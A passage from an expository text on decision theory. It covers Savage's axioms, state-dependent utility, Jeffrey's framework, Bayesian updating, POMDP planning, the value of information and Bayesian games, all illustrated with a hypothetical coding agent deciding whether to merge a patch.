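P6 is similar to continuity. It requires that if the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, we can divide the world into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's result on any one of them, to any outcome, doesn't change the preference. The possible results of a long enough series of coin tosses are such events. An agent that refuses to accept any chance of breaking the service violates P6, just as it violated continuity.

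P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under P7, if the agent finds $f$ at least as good as each outcome that $g$ might produce, it finds $f$ at least as good as $g$. The same holds with "at least as bad".

### From "more likely" to a number

The proof starts by defining "more likely" through bets. Event $E$ is more likely than $F$ for an agent if the agent would rather have a prize on $E$ than the same prize on $F$. P4 guarantees that this ordering doesn't depend on the prize. P2 gives the ordering something like additivity, because adding the same consolation prize to both bets, payable on an event that overlaps neither $E$ nor $F$, doesn't change the agent's choice between them.

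An ordering with these properties still may not fit any numerical probabilities. Gaifman and Liu mention a counterexample with only five states, which Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published in 1959. Even when an ordering does fit some probabilities, it may fit many different sets of them. The table for the patch decision has a handful of states, and preferences among acts defined on it would usually only narrow the probabilities to a range.

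P6 solves both problems by supplying a fine enough ruler. Suppose the agent treats all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. It would rather bet on the patch being sound than on any 614 of the sequences, but it would rather bet on 615 of them than on the patch. Its probability for "sound" must then lie between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. Longer sequences narrow the interval, and the probability is the limit. (Savage's own proof makes do with divisions whose parts are only nearly equal.)

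Savage shows that once every event has a probability, the agent must be indifferent between any two acts that yield the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Acts with finitely many outcomes therefore behave like lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument gives the utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) states in full the theorem that preferences satisfy P1 to P7 exactly when a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function represent them by expected utility. The first edition of Savage's book discussed unbounded utilities at some length before Peter Fishburn noticed that the postulates rule them out.

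The theorem derives probabilities from preferences, while a person deciding about an omelet presumably starts with how likely the egg is to be rotten and how annoying a dirty saucer would be. *On rereading Savage* likewise recommends starting with explicit probabilities and utilities in practice and working out the preferences they imply. A designer can do that, but someone observing a finished agent has to infer its probabilities from its preferences, which in the theorem's pure form means asking about an enormous number of bets.

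### Adding a roulette wheel

In 1963, Anscombe and Aumann found a much shorter way to derive probabilities from choices. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe its central idea as using objective probabilities as a yardstick for subjective ones. For example, the agreed odds of a roulette wheel can be used to measure an agent's beliefs about a horse race, whose odds nobody can look up. An act in this framework therefore assigns each state a lottery with known odds instead of a single outcome.

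In the version that Fishburn later made standard, the agent's preferences among such acts satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and the agent is not indifferent among all acts. The preferences also satisfy monotonicity, which means that if one act's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act is at least as good overall. Together these conditions are equivalent to expected utility with a unique probability for each state, although "unique" needs some qualification, as the next example shows.

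To measure the coding agent's probability that the patch is sound, the operator offers it a choice between receiving a prize if the patch is sound and receiving the same prize with probability $q$, using a random-number generator the agent trusts. The operator varies $q$ as before. If the agent is indifferent at $q = 0.6$, its probability that the patch is sound is 0.6.

Its probability for "faulty" must then be 0.4. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives a bet on "sound" or a bet on "faulty", each for the same prize, and that the prize is worth 1 and no prize is worth 0. Exactly one of the bets would pay, whatever the patch's condition, so the agent has a 50 per cent chance of the prize and this mixture of bets is worth 0.5. By independence, the mixture's value is also half the sum of the values of the two bets, so those values add up to 1.

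The earlier lotteries gave "nothing ships" a utility of 0.7, so

$$EU(\text{merge}) = 0.6\times 1 + 0.4\times 0 = 0.6, \qquad EU(\text{hold}) = 0.7.$$

The agent holds the patch, even though it thinks the patch is more likely sound than not.

The shortcut requires the agent to accept the wheel's stated odds and not to care whether someone spins the wheel before or after the horse race. A course appendix from UCLA states the second requirement as a separate assumption, and the argument that the two probabilities add up to 1 relied on it. If the coin lands first, the agent ends up holding one uncertain bet, but if it lands after the patch's condition is settled, the agent faces a 50 per cent chance in either state. An agent that dislikes unknown odds, as many people do in the Ellsberg choices, may prefer the coin to land afterwards. In Fishburn's version, the assumption is implicit in the notation,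 which defines a mixture of acts state by state.

Deriving probabilities from choices is usually the most practical method for an agent that anyone can question. One difficulty is that making one real choice can prevent us from observing others. Savage gives the example of a hot man who chooses a swim over a shower or a beer. Once he is entitled to the swim, we can't find out which of the other two he would have preferred. W. Allen Wallis suggested having him rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever of the pair he ranked higher. An operator could use the same procedure with merging, holding and a set of wheel bets, so that every part of the agent's ranking might affect the outcome.

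### The same choices with different beliefs

The figure of 0.6 rests on an assumption that no choice among these acts can test. Here are two models of the coding agent.

| | Patch sound | Patch faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model A: utilities multiplied by | 1 | 1 |
| Model B: probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Model B: utilities multiplied by | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In model B the agent is more confident in the patch, but everything at stake matters twice as much to it if the patch is faulty. Expected utility depends on the probability and the multiplier only through their product, and the products are the same in both models ($0.75\times 0.8=0.6$ and $0.25\times 1.6=0.4$). Merging is therefore worth 0.6 in both models and holding is worth 0.7. Every other act defined on these two states also has the same expected utility in both, so the ranking of acts is the same. The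 prize test also gives 60 per cent in both models.

The theorems give a unique probability, but only among models whose utilities are *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome has the same utility in every state. P3 and P4 don't establish state-independence. In model B the agent ranks the outcomes the same way whether the patch is sound or faulty, and its preferences between bets don't change with the prize. This agent satisfies every postulate that the agent in model A satisfies.

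The difference doesn't affect predictions of this agent's choices among these acts, but it matters to an operator who has the same threshold of 0.7 and wants to use the agent's probability to decide whether to merge the patch. The operator should hold the patch if the probability is 0.6 and merge it if the probability is 0.75. Likewise, if the agent reports a probability of 75 per cent, bets that imply 60 per cent don't show that the report is false.

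Extra computing time would be a bad prize, since an agent may need it more if it has a faulty patch to repair. When Savage describes offering someone a dollar for correctly guessing that one of two eggs is good, he adds that both eggs will be exchanged for good ones whatever happens, so that breakfast doesn't depend on the answer. The operator could similarly promise to take the patch away after the bet and deal with it separately. Choosing the prize carefully and making this promise would make state-independence more plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from knowledge of the agent or its situation, not from the bets.

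### Small worlds

Savage faced the same problem when he asked how a model of one decision relates to the whole of life. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. A small model treats these as three certain outcomes, but in a larger model each is an act with uncertain results. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and either car will be a mistake if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money.

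Suppose that probabilities and utilities in the larger model are the correct ones. A small model can satisfy all seven postulates and still produce different probabilities. If $D$ is the difference in value between a good and a bad small-world outcome, Savage's formula for the small-world probability of an event $B$ is

$$Q(B)=\frac{P(B)\,E(D\mid B)}{E(D)}.$$

Here $E$ is an average taken in the larger model. With true probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and average stakes of 0.8 and 1.6, the small model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which reflect both how likely each state is and how much is at stake in it. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities match those of the larger world, and a *pseudo-microcosm* if it merely satisfies the postulates.

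Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere, although Savage meant it only for small worlds. A more specific concern with the formula is that "service breaks" covers both a short outage at night and a long one during the busiest hour of the year. If the patches that people rush out at busy times are also the most likely to be faulty, the agent's bets will reflect the stakes as well as its beliefs, and splitting the outcome in two would be safer.

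### Impossible acts

Describing outcomes in more detail creates another problem. Savage's proof needs a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that produces that outcome in every state, and some of these acts are absurd. In the omelet problem, one of them produces a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu accept that a cook can imagine such an act, but the cook must also take it seriously enough to rank it against ordinary options. For the coding agent, the equivalent is an act that results in "fix works" even when the patch is faulty.

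We could relabel that outcome "service runs normally", which somebody else's patch might achieve. But vague labels make P3 less plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the conflict with a choice of drinks. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so to keep the outcome's value fixed, we have to describe it as "lemonade in hot weather". The constant act for that outcome then has to deliver lemonade in hot weather even when the weather is cold.

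Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, provided the agent isn't indifferent between them and each act under consideration has only finitely many outcomes. The coding agent plausibly has two. It can hold the patch, so that nothing ships, or shut the service down itself, whatever the patch's condition. Bets paying one of these outcomes or the other determine the probability of "sound", again 0.6. Merging gives "fix works" with that probability and "service breaks" otherwise, and the agent finds it as good as a 6/7 chance of "nothing ships", with "service breaks" otherwise. If "nothing ships" has a utility of 1 and "service breaks" 0, the utility of "fix works" must be

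$$\frac{6/7}{0.6}=\frac{10}{7}.$$

That is the old scale divided by 0.7, and nobody had to ask the agent about a faulty patch that works. The measurement still assumes that the two constant outcomes are worth the same in both states. When that assumption holds, this is the version of Savage's theory to use for an agent with a short list of real options. Gaifman and Liu think such a theory only needs to handle finitely many options and outcomes.

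### Acts as propositions

The sure-thing principle also goes wrong if the agent's acts influence the states. Suppose a modeller uses "outage this week" and "no outage this week" as the states. In either case, the agent may prefer to have merged the patch, because it contains some useful features. The principle then seems to imply that the agent should merge it, even if merging would cause the outage. The usual remedy is to pick states that the acts can't affect, such as whether the patch is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requires knowing which states the agent considers independent of its acts. That is already a fact about the agent's beliefs, which the theory was supposed to derive.

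Richard Jeffrey's theory (1965) does without the division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent has beliefs and desires about propositions, and an act is just a proposition that it can make true. If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the different ways in which $p$ could be true, the desirability of $p$ is

$$Des(p)=\sum_i P(p_i\mid p)\,Des(p_i).$$

The probabilities are conditional on $p$, so they can change with the act. Suppose a human reviewer reads every merged patch and repairs half of the faulty ones before they do any harm. Given that the agent merges, the chance of a working fix is $0.6+0.2=0.8$. Merging then has a desirability of 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 for holding. To get the same answer from a table of states, the modeller would have to add a column for faulty patches that the reviewer would catch.

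The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. It requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous over a set of propositions that we can always divide more finely. Its distinctive axiom is *averaging*: if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is never better than both or worse than both. Averaging is weaker than the sure-thing principle and doesn't directly conflict with Allais's choices.

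The other axiom, *impartiality*, provides a test for equal probability. If $p$ and $q$ are incompatible and equally desirable, and "$p$ or $r$" is as desirable as "$q$ or $r$" for some better or worse alternative $r$, then $p$ and $q$ must be equally likely. The two combinations must then be equally desirable for any other $r$ as well. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

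Even so, the theorem determines much less than Savage's. For example, if the desirability of things as they stand is zero, an agent could give "sound" a probability of 0.6, with a desirability of 0.4 however it comes about, and "faulty" a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of −0.6. Multiplying each proposition's probability by $1-Des$ and dividing its desirability by the same number gives "sound" a probability of 0.36 and a desirability of about 0.67, and "faulty" a probability of 0.64 and a desirability of −0.375. Every proposition built from these keeps its place in the preference ordering. The same preferences therefore allow one observer to say that the agent expects the patch to be sound and another to say that it expects a fault.

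James Joyce doesn't regard this as a defect, since he sees no reason why preferences alone should settle what someone believes. He would add axioms about comparative belief, which make the probabilities unique. Richard Bradley gets the same result by letting the agent have preferences about conditional statements. For an AI system, the extra information might come from its reports or its internal workings, if the modeller has reason to trust them.

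Jeffrey's framework suits an agent whose actions change the probabilities it cares about, or that has to reason about its own behaviour as part of the world. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework, which describes beliefs and utilities, from the decision rule, and notes that one framework can express several rules. A modeller can therefore adopt Jeffrey's framework without using his formula as the rule for choosing.

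### States that the modeller has to discover

These approaches all assume that the modeller and the agent divide up the possibilities in the same way. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) drops that assumption. The agent chooses between simple programs of the form "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$", where $t$ is a statement that may be true or false, and $a$ and $b$ are actions or further programs. An example is "if the test passes then merge else hold". The paper derives states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences among these programs.

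A *cancellation* axiom replaces the sure-thing principle. Suppose one pair of programs is "merge only on a pass" and "merge only on a fail", and another is "merge" and "hold". Whatever the result of the test, each pair contains one program that merges and one that holds. So if the agent likes "merge only on a pass" at least as much as "merge", it must like "hold" at least as much as "merge only on a fail". The full axiom extends this rule from pairs to lists of any length. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but the representation is then less tightly determined.

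Starting with programs lets a model treat two descriptions of one fact as different facts for the agent. Blume and colleagues apply this to an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982) on treatments for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients out of 100 survive surgery or radiation, and others read how many die. The figures were equivalent, but 18 per cent chose radiation in the survival version and 44 per cent in the mortality version. A model can represent this by including states in which "68 are alive after a year" is true and "32 are dead after a year" is false. A model of someone who recognises that the statements are equivalent has no such states.

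A language model that merges a patch when given "95 of 100 tests pass" but holds it when given "5 of 100 tests fail" would need the same treatment. In a standard table, its choices are inconsistent. With derived states, they may be consistent, and the probability of the states where one sentence is true and the other false measures how much the wording matters.

This freedom makes the theory easier to satisfy. Blume and colleagues cite a result by Grabiszewski (2016) that if preferences in a finite table are complete, transitive and monotone, some larger table exists in which they maximise expected utility. The modeller therefore has to decide in advance which sentences the agent must treat as equivalent.

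## Updating on observations and choosing a policy

The coding agent's bets imply that it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the patch being sound. It needs a probability of at least 0.7 to merge, so it does not merge yet. Suppose it can first run a test that passes 90 per cent of sound patches and 20 per cent of faulty ones. The agent then has to work out how probable it is that the patch is sound after each result, and whether the test is worth running.

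### Why a consistent planner uses Bayes's rule

The agent should expect a pass with probability $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.2=0.62$, of which 0.54 comes from sound patches. By Bayes's rule, a pass raises the agent's probability that the patch is sound to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.871, and a fail lowers it to 0.06/0.38, or about 0.158. In general, *conditioning* on an event $E$ rules out the states outside $E$ and divides the probability of each remaining state by $P(E)$.

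Savage's postulates describe preferences at a single time, so they need some help to reach this rule. Let $f\succsim_E g$ mean that the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ after learning $E$. *Dynamic consistency* requires the agent to carry out the plans it would have made:

$$f\succsim_E g\quad\text{if and only if}\quad f_E h\succsim g_E h.$$

*Consequentialism* requires the agent to ignore branches that can no longer occur, so after a pass it doesn't matter what each plan prescribed for a fail.

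By the sure-thing principle, the choice of $h$ makes no difference to the right-hand side. If the agent maximises expected utility, the terms outside $E$ cancel, and it prefers $f_E h$ to $g_E h$ or is indifferent exactly when

$$\sum_{s\in E}P(s)\,u(f(s))\ \geq\ \sum_{s\in E}P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

Dividing both sides by $P(E)$ turns each $P(s)$ into $P(s\mid E)$. The agent's later preferences therefore rank options by expected utility under the conditioned probabilities and, given state-independent utilities, only one set of probabilities can represent those preferences. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gave the first explicit proof in a setting where all the probabilities are subjective.

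An agent that updates less than Bayes's rule requires will abandon some of its own plans. Suppose a pass raises the coding agent's probability only to 0.65. Before the test, the agent prefers "merge only on a pass" to holding, but after a pass it holds. *Conservative Updating* (2021) proposes a weaker axiom that permits this. Under that axiom, the agent must switch to merging after a pass only if it also preferred merging to holding before the test, which it did not do in this example.

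A trader could exploit such an agent. Before the test, the trader sells it a ticket for 0.87 that pays 1 if the patch is sound, with a refund if the test fails. The agent also pays 0.06 for a ticket that pays 0.1 if the test passes. Both prices are slightly below the tickets' values under the agent's initial probabilities. After a pass, the trader buys the first ticket back for 0.66, which is more than the agent now thinks it is worth. The agent loses 0.17 overall if the test passes and 0.06 if it fails.

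An agent that foresaw the last trade would refuse the first. But Brian Skyrms showed that even agents that reason backwards from their later choices can end up with a sure loss if they plan to update in any way other than conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his argument uses specially contrived decision problems, so it is weak evidence that an agent that updates differently would lose out in an ordinary deployment.

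### When a plan and a later choice conflict

Agents that violate independence have a more basic problem, because an observation can make them want to abandon their own plan. The risk-weighted model of the coding agent, for example, squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. Suppose there is an 89 per cent chance of a release freeze, in which nothing ships. Without a freeze, the agent can hold or merge a patch that has a 10/11 chance of being sound. Before it knows whether there is a freeze, it values holding at 0.49 and merging at about 0.485, so it plans to hold. Once it learns that there is no freeze, it values merging at $(10/11)^2$, or about 0.83, and wants to merge.

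The Encyclopedia compares three ways of dealing with such conflicts. A *naive* agent starts on the best plan without asking whether it will follow through. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best option given those predictions, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before passing the sirens. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan. In the freeze example, the resolute agent holds because of a freeze that didn't happen, which violates consequentialism. The sophisticated agent would give up a little utility to remove its own option to merge.

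The Encyclopedia doubts that resolute choice makes sense if a preference is what the agent would choose at the time. For an AI system, though, a developer can build a program that commits to a plan and never reconsiders it. The modeller should then treat the commitment as the only choice, because the later "choices" are just the plan running. (Agents with several probability distributions can have the same conflict. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that one common kind is dynamically consistent only under restrictions on those distributions and on what the agent can learn.)

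### Surprises and distrust

Conditioning divides by $P(E)$, so it is undefined if the agent gave $E$ probability zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) points out that dynamic consistency places no restriction on beliefs after such events. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, handle these events with a *conditional probability system*, which specifies in advance a distribution for every event the agent might learn, including those it considers impossible. They treat the extra distributions as the analyst's account of how the agent would react, not as beliefs the agent already holds.

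Conditioning can't correct an agent's false belief if the agent's policy keeps it from seeing evidence against that belief. In one story, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise, and every sunrise seems to confirm the belief. A coding agent that wrongly believes all of one contributor's patches are faulty, and has no way to test them, will hold them all back and never see one work.

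An agent can also appear to violate Bayes's rule because it doubts the test's stated error rates. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, represent such an agent as giving weight $\tau$ to the stated rates and $1-\tau$ to some other account of how the result was produced. Suppose the coding agent thinks there is an even chance that the result is a coin toss. It then expects the test to pass 70 per cent of sound patches and 35 per cent of faulty ones, so a pass raises its probability that the patch is sound only to 0.75.

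Rare results can reveal this distrust. Suppose a stricter test passes 9 per cent of sound patches and 2 per cent of faulty ones. The ratio is the same as before, so an agent that trusted the figures would still move to 0.871. The distrustful agent moves only to about 0.63, because it thinks an unexpected pass is more likely to have come from a coin toss. An agent that updated slowly but responded only to the ratio would move equally far after both tests. Noor and Yang also report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as if they did not fully trust the information they received. A modeller who finds an AI system "underreacting" to evidence should therefore check whether it believes the description of the evidence.

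### Planning with a hidden state

So far the agent has learned about a world that stands still. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP as a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $\Omega$ of observations, together with three functions:

- a transition rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
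- an observation rule $O(o\mid s',a)$, which gives the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives the immediate payoff of action $a$ in state $s$.

The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Here the rewards represent the agent's utilities, not its training scores.

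After each action, the agent updates its belief $b$ in two steps. It first predicts the new state using the transition rule:

$$\bar b(s')=\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

Then it conditions on the observation:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''}O(o\mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}.$$

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three, each equally likely, and tries to move east, which works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes it west. If the end of the row blocks its move, it stays put. The prediction step gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the squares from west to east. If the robot doesn't see the goal, it rules out the third square and rescales the others to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and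 still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square rises to 0.736, since it probably started there and pushed against the wall twice.

In the basic patch decision, the prediction step leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged, because the patch doesn't change while the test runs. But suppose other programmers change the surrounding code every night, with a 10 per cent chance each time of making a sound patch faulty. The agent's probability that the patch is sound is 0.871 right after the patch passes the test, and falls to 0.784 after one night, 0.705 after two and 0.635 after three. If the agent waits three nights, it should no longer merge on the basis of the old pass.

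### Why the belief can replace the history

The belief captures everything in the history that is relevant to the decision. Future observations and rewards depend on the past only through the current state, and updating the belief requires only the previous belief, the last action and the new observation. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore call the belief a *sufficient statistic*. The same plan is optimal after any two histories that lead to the same belief.

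This reduces the number of cases to plan for in the earlier example of ten tests. If all ten have the same error rates, and their errors are independent once the patch's condition is fixed, only the number of passes affects the belief. The 1,024 patterns of results then produce 11 beliefs, and the agent should merge if at least six tests pass. The probability that the patch is good is about 0.75 after six passes and about 0.08 after five.

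The summary is sufficient only if the state includes everything about the past that still matters to the agent. If the agent cares whether it followed its operator's procedure, the state must record whether it did. The most likely state alone is not a sufficient summary. With a belief of 0.6 in "sound", an agent that treated "sound" as certain would merge immediately, although holding is better.

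Once beliefs stand in for histories, the agent can plan backwards from the end. Let $V_t(b)$ be the highest expected total reward available with $t$ steps left, with $V_0=0$, and let $b_{a,o}$ be the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. Then

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b_{a,o})\Big].$$

This is the *Bellman equation* over beliefs. The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects, and the second is the value of continuing optimally, averaged over what it might observe. The equation has no separate term for gathering information, so a test is worth running only because of the decisions it improves. The method relies on dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which Galanis notes are the basis of dynamic programming. Without them, the choice that looks best at a later step may differ from the one the agent wants to plan now.

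### The value of the test

Let $b$ be the probability that the patch is sound. Merging pays 1 if it is sound and 0 otherwise, holding pays 0.7, and either action ends the problem. With one free test and no discounting, the agent has three plans worth considering:

| Plan | Expected utility | Value at $b=0.6$ | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $0.7$ | 0.7 | $b$ is below 0.341 |
| Merge | $b$ | 0.6 | $b$ is above 0.949 |
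| Test, merge only on a pass | $0.56+0.41b$ | 0.806 | $b$ is between these values |

If the fix has a prior probability of 0.6 of working, the best plan is to test it and merge only on a pass. This plan ships a working fix 54 per cent of the time, breaks the service 8 per cent of the time and ships nothing 38 per cent of the time, so its expected utility is $0.54+0.38\times 0.7=0.806$. Without the test, the best plan is to hold, which has a utility of 0.7, so the agent should be willing to give up to 0.106 in utility to run the test. A test that never made mistakes would raise expected utility by 0.18 over holding.

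On a graph, each plan is a straight line in $b$, and the value of the problem at each point is the height of the highest line. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value function of any POMDP with finitely many steps is likewise made of flat pieces and *convex*, meaning it never bends downwards. An agent with $b$ near the middle of its range often does worse than one with $b$ near either end because it can't match its action to the state as well.

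Suppose there is a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, and running either test reduces utility by 0.05. (Repeating the first test would not help if it always gave the same result.) If the first test passes, running the second would raise expected utility from 0.871 to 0.917, before subtracting the 0.05. The gain of about 0.046 is less than 0.05, so the agent should merge without running the second test. If each test reduced utility by 0.04 instead, the agent should run the second test and merge only if that passes too. If the first test fails, the agent should hold in both cases, because a pass on the second test would only bring its probability back up to 0.46.

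These are the values the agent expects, and they are correct only if its model is correct. If the test actually passes 60 per cent of faulty patches, "merge only on a pass" has an expected utility of 0.694, which is worse than holding, but the agent will still expect 0.806. An agent that is unsure of the error rate can include it in the hidden state, as Levine suggests for unknown transition rules, and learn about it from later failures.

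### When free information helps

An agent never expects to do worse by looking at a free test result. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question about why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's book.

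The proof works by splitting each act's expected utility according to the test result:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Hold | 0.434 | 0.266 | 0.70 |

The agent must choose one row if it has no test, but with the test it can take the larger number in each column, which gives $0.54+0.266=0.806$. The sum of the column maxima is never less than the largest row total, and equals it only if some act is best whatever the result. At a prior of 0.96, for example, even a failed test would leave the agent with a probability of 0.75, so it would merge anyway and the test would add no expected utility.

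Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the conditions that the proof needs. The observation must involve no expense, delay or other loss, and it must not affect the events that determine whether the acts succeed, which rules out a test that might itself crash the service. The agent must also maximise expected utility, condition on what it learns and know beforehand that it will do both. The risk-weighted agent doesn't qualify. It would rather not learn whether there is a freeze, because the news would lead it to merge and it currently plans to hold. Lara Buchak defends such an agent by distinguishing what is rational for forming beliefs from what is rational for getting what one wants.

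The least obvious condition is that the possible pieces of evidence must form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, the evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. When the position is odd, a glance therefore always makes "even" more likely, and vice versa. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "odd", or for one on "even", should decline both before looking, but after looking they will buy the one that loses.

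One might object that the person could work out the hand's position from having received this evidence and not some other. Ahmed and Salow reply that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. This problem doesn't arise in a POMDP, because the agent receives one definite observation and conditions on having received it. So the example is more a reason for caution about fitting a POMDP to a system that can't always tell exactly what evidence it has.

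### Comparing tests

Good's theorem compares having an observation with not having it, while David Blackwell compared one source of information with another. He called a test an *experiment*, meaning something that assigns each state a probability distribution over results. One experiment is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its results by randomly altering the other's results, without looking at the state. For example, suppose a reporting system replaces a quarter of the coding agent's test results with coin tosses. The reports then show a pass for 80 per cent of sound patches and 27.5 per cent of faulty ones. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that anyone can turn the better experiment into the worse one by throwing information away, but that this generally can't be reversed.

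By Blackwell's theorem, experiment B is a garbling of experiment A exactly when every expected-utility maximiser that conditions on the results does at least as well with A as with B, whatever its prior and utilities. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third equivalent condition, that any decision strategy achievable with B is also achievable with A. The comparison assumes the experiments concern the same states and cost the same.

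Most pairs of tests can't be ranked in the same order for every agent. Suppose a strict test passes only 50 per cent of sound patches but just 1 per cent of faulty ones. The coding agent would do worse with this test than with the original, as its best plan would be worth about 0.787. A more cautious agent might give "nothing ships" a utility of 0.9. A pass on the original test leaves its probability that the patch is sound at 0.871, which is below 0.9, so it holds whatever the result and the test is worthless to it. A pass on the strict test raises that probability to 0.987, so it merges, and the test is worth about 0.026. Neither test is a garbling of the other, and which is more informative depends on the agent using it. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two states, the two kinds of error are enough to determine whether one experiment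 dominates another.

### Other agents with unknown aims

The hidden state may include the aims of another agent, which may itself be trying to work out what the first agent believes. Modeling this seems to require an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. In the late 1960s, Harsanyi proposed representing all of an agent's private information, including its aims and its beliefs about others, as its *type*. Chance draws the types from a probability distribution that every agent knows, the *common prior*. Each agent learns its own type and conditions the prior on it. This turns an uncertain conflict into an ordinary game in which chance moves first and each agent sees only part of that move.

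Analysts usually look for an *equilibrium* of this game. In *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch (2025) describes an equilibrium as a set of acts from which no agent has an incentive to deviate alone.

Suppose the coding agent has no test of its own and relies on a contributor's report. An honest contributor reports the true result of the original test. A hostile one always submits a faulty patch, wants the service to break and can fake a pass. In the first case, 10 per cent of contributors are hostile and two-thirds of honest contributors' patches are sound, so the overall chance of a sound patch is still 0.6. If hostile contributors always fake a pass, the probability that a patch is sound given a reported pass is 0.54/0.70, or about 0.77. The agent should therefore merge the patch, and because it does, faking a pass is also the hostile contributor's best choice.

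In the second case, 20 per cent of contributors are hostile, and three-quarters of the patches from honest contributors are sound. The overall chance that a patch is sound is again 0.6, but after a reported pass it is now 0.54/0.78, or about 0.69, so the agent should hold. The hostile contributor can't do better by reporting a fail, so this is an equilibrium too. The two cases would look identical in a model that recorded only the patch's overall chance of being sound.

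The main objection is to the common prior. Savage's theory allows rational agents to start with different probabilities, and in most real encounters nobody drew the agents' types from a known distribution. Suppose the coding agent thinks that 10 per cent of contributors are hostile, but a hostile contributor thinks the agreed figure is 20 per cent. The contributor expects the agent to hold, so it won't fake a pass if doing so takes any effort. The agent still allows for fakes, though none arrive. Defenders of the common prior reply that differences in belief should come from differences in information. That is more plausible for two copies of one model than for systems from different developers. Modellers can instead give each agent its own prior, but they then need evidence about what each agent thinks the others believe.

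### The cost of exact planning

The computation needed for exact planning grows rapidly with the number of steps planned ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues represent a plan as a *policy tree*, which gives a first action and then a smaller tree for each possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step trees, 27 two-step trees, 2,187 three-step trees and more than 14 million four-step trees. Most of these are never the best choice at any belief, so a planner can discard them as it goes. Before each round of discarding, however, the simplest exact method has to build a set of trees whose size grows exponentially with the number of observations.

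Their *witness algorithm* avoids some of this work by searching for a belief at which the current set of trees gives too low a value, then adding the tree that is best there. It was faster than earlier methods in their experiments, but it still takes exponential time on some problems. They also explain why a fully efficient method is unlikely. If an algorithm could always compute the next value function in time polynomial in the size of the problem and of the old and new value functions, then NP would equal RP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is true.

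Even keeping an exact belief may be impossible. If a program has 30 possible faults, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion states, and the conditioning step has to sum probabilities over all of them. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller combine reinforcement learning with approximate beliefs that stay fairly close to the true ones. A simple approximation would store a separate probability for each of the 30 faults, but this would lose the information that some faults tend to occur together.

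*Variational* methods choose the best approximation from a restricted family of distributions. In the version that Levine describes, the agent picks the $q$ that minimises

$$\sum_s q(s)\,\log\frac{q(s)}{O(o\mid s,a)\,\bar b(s)}.$$

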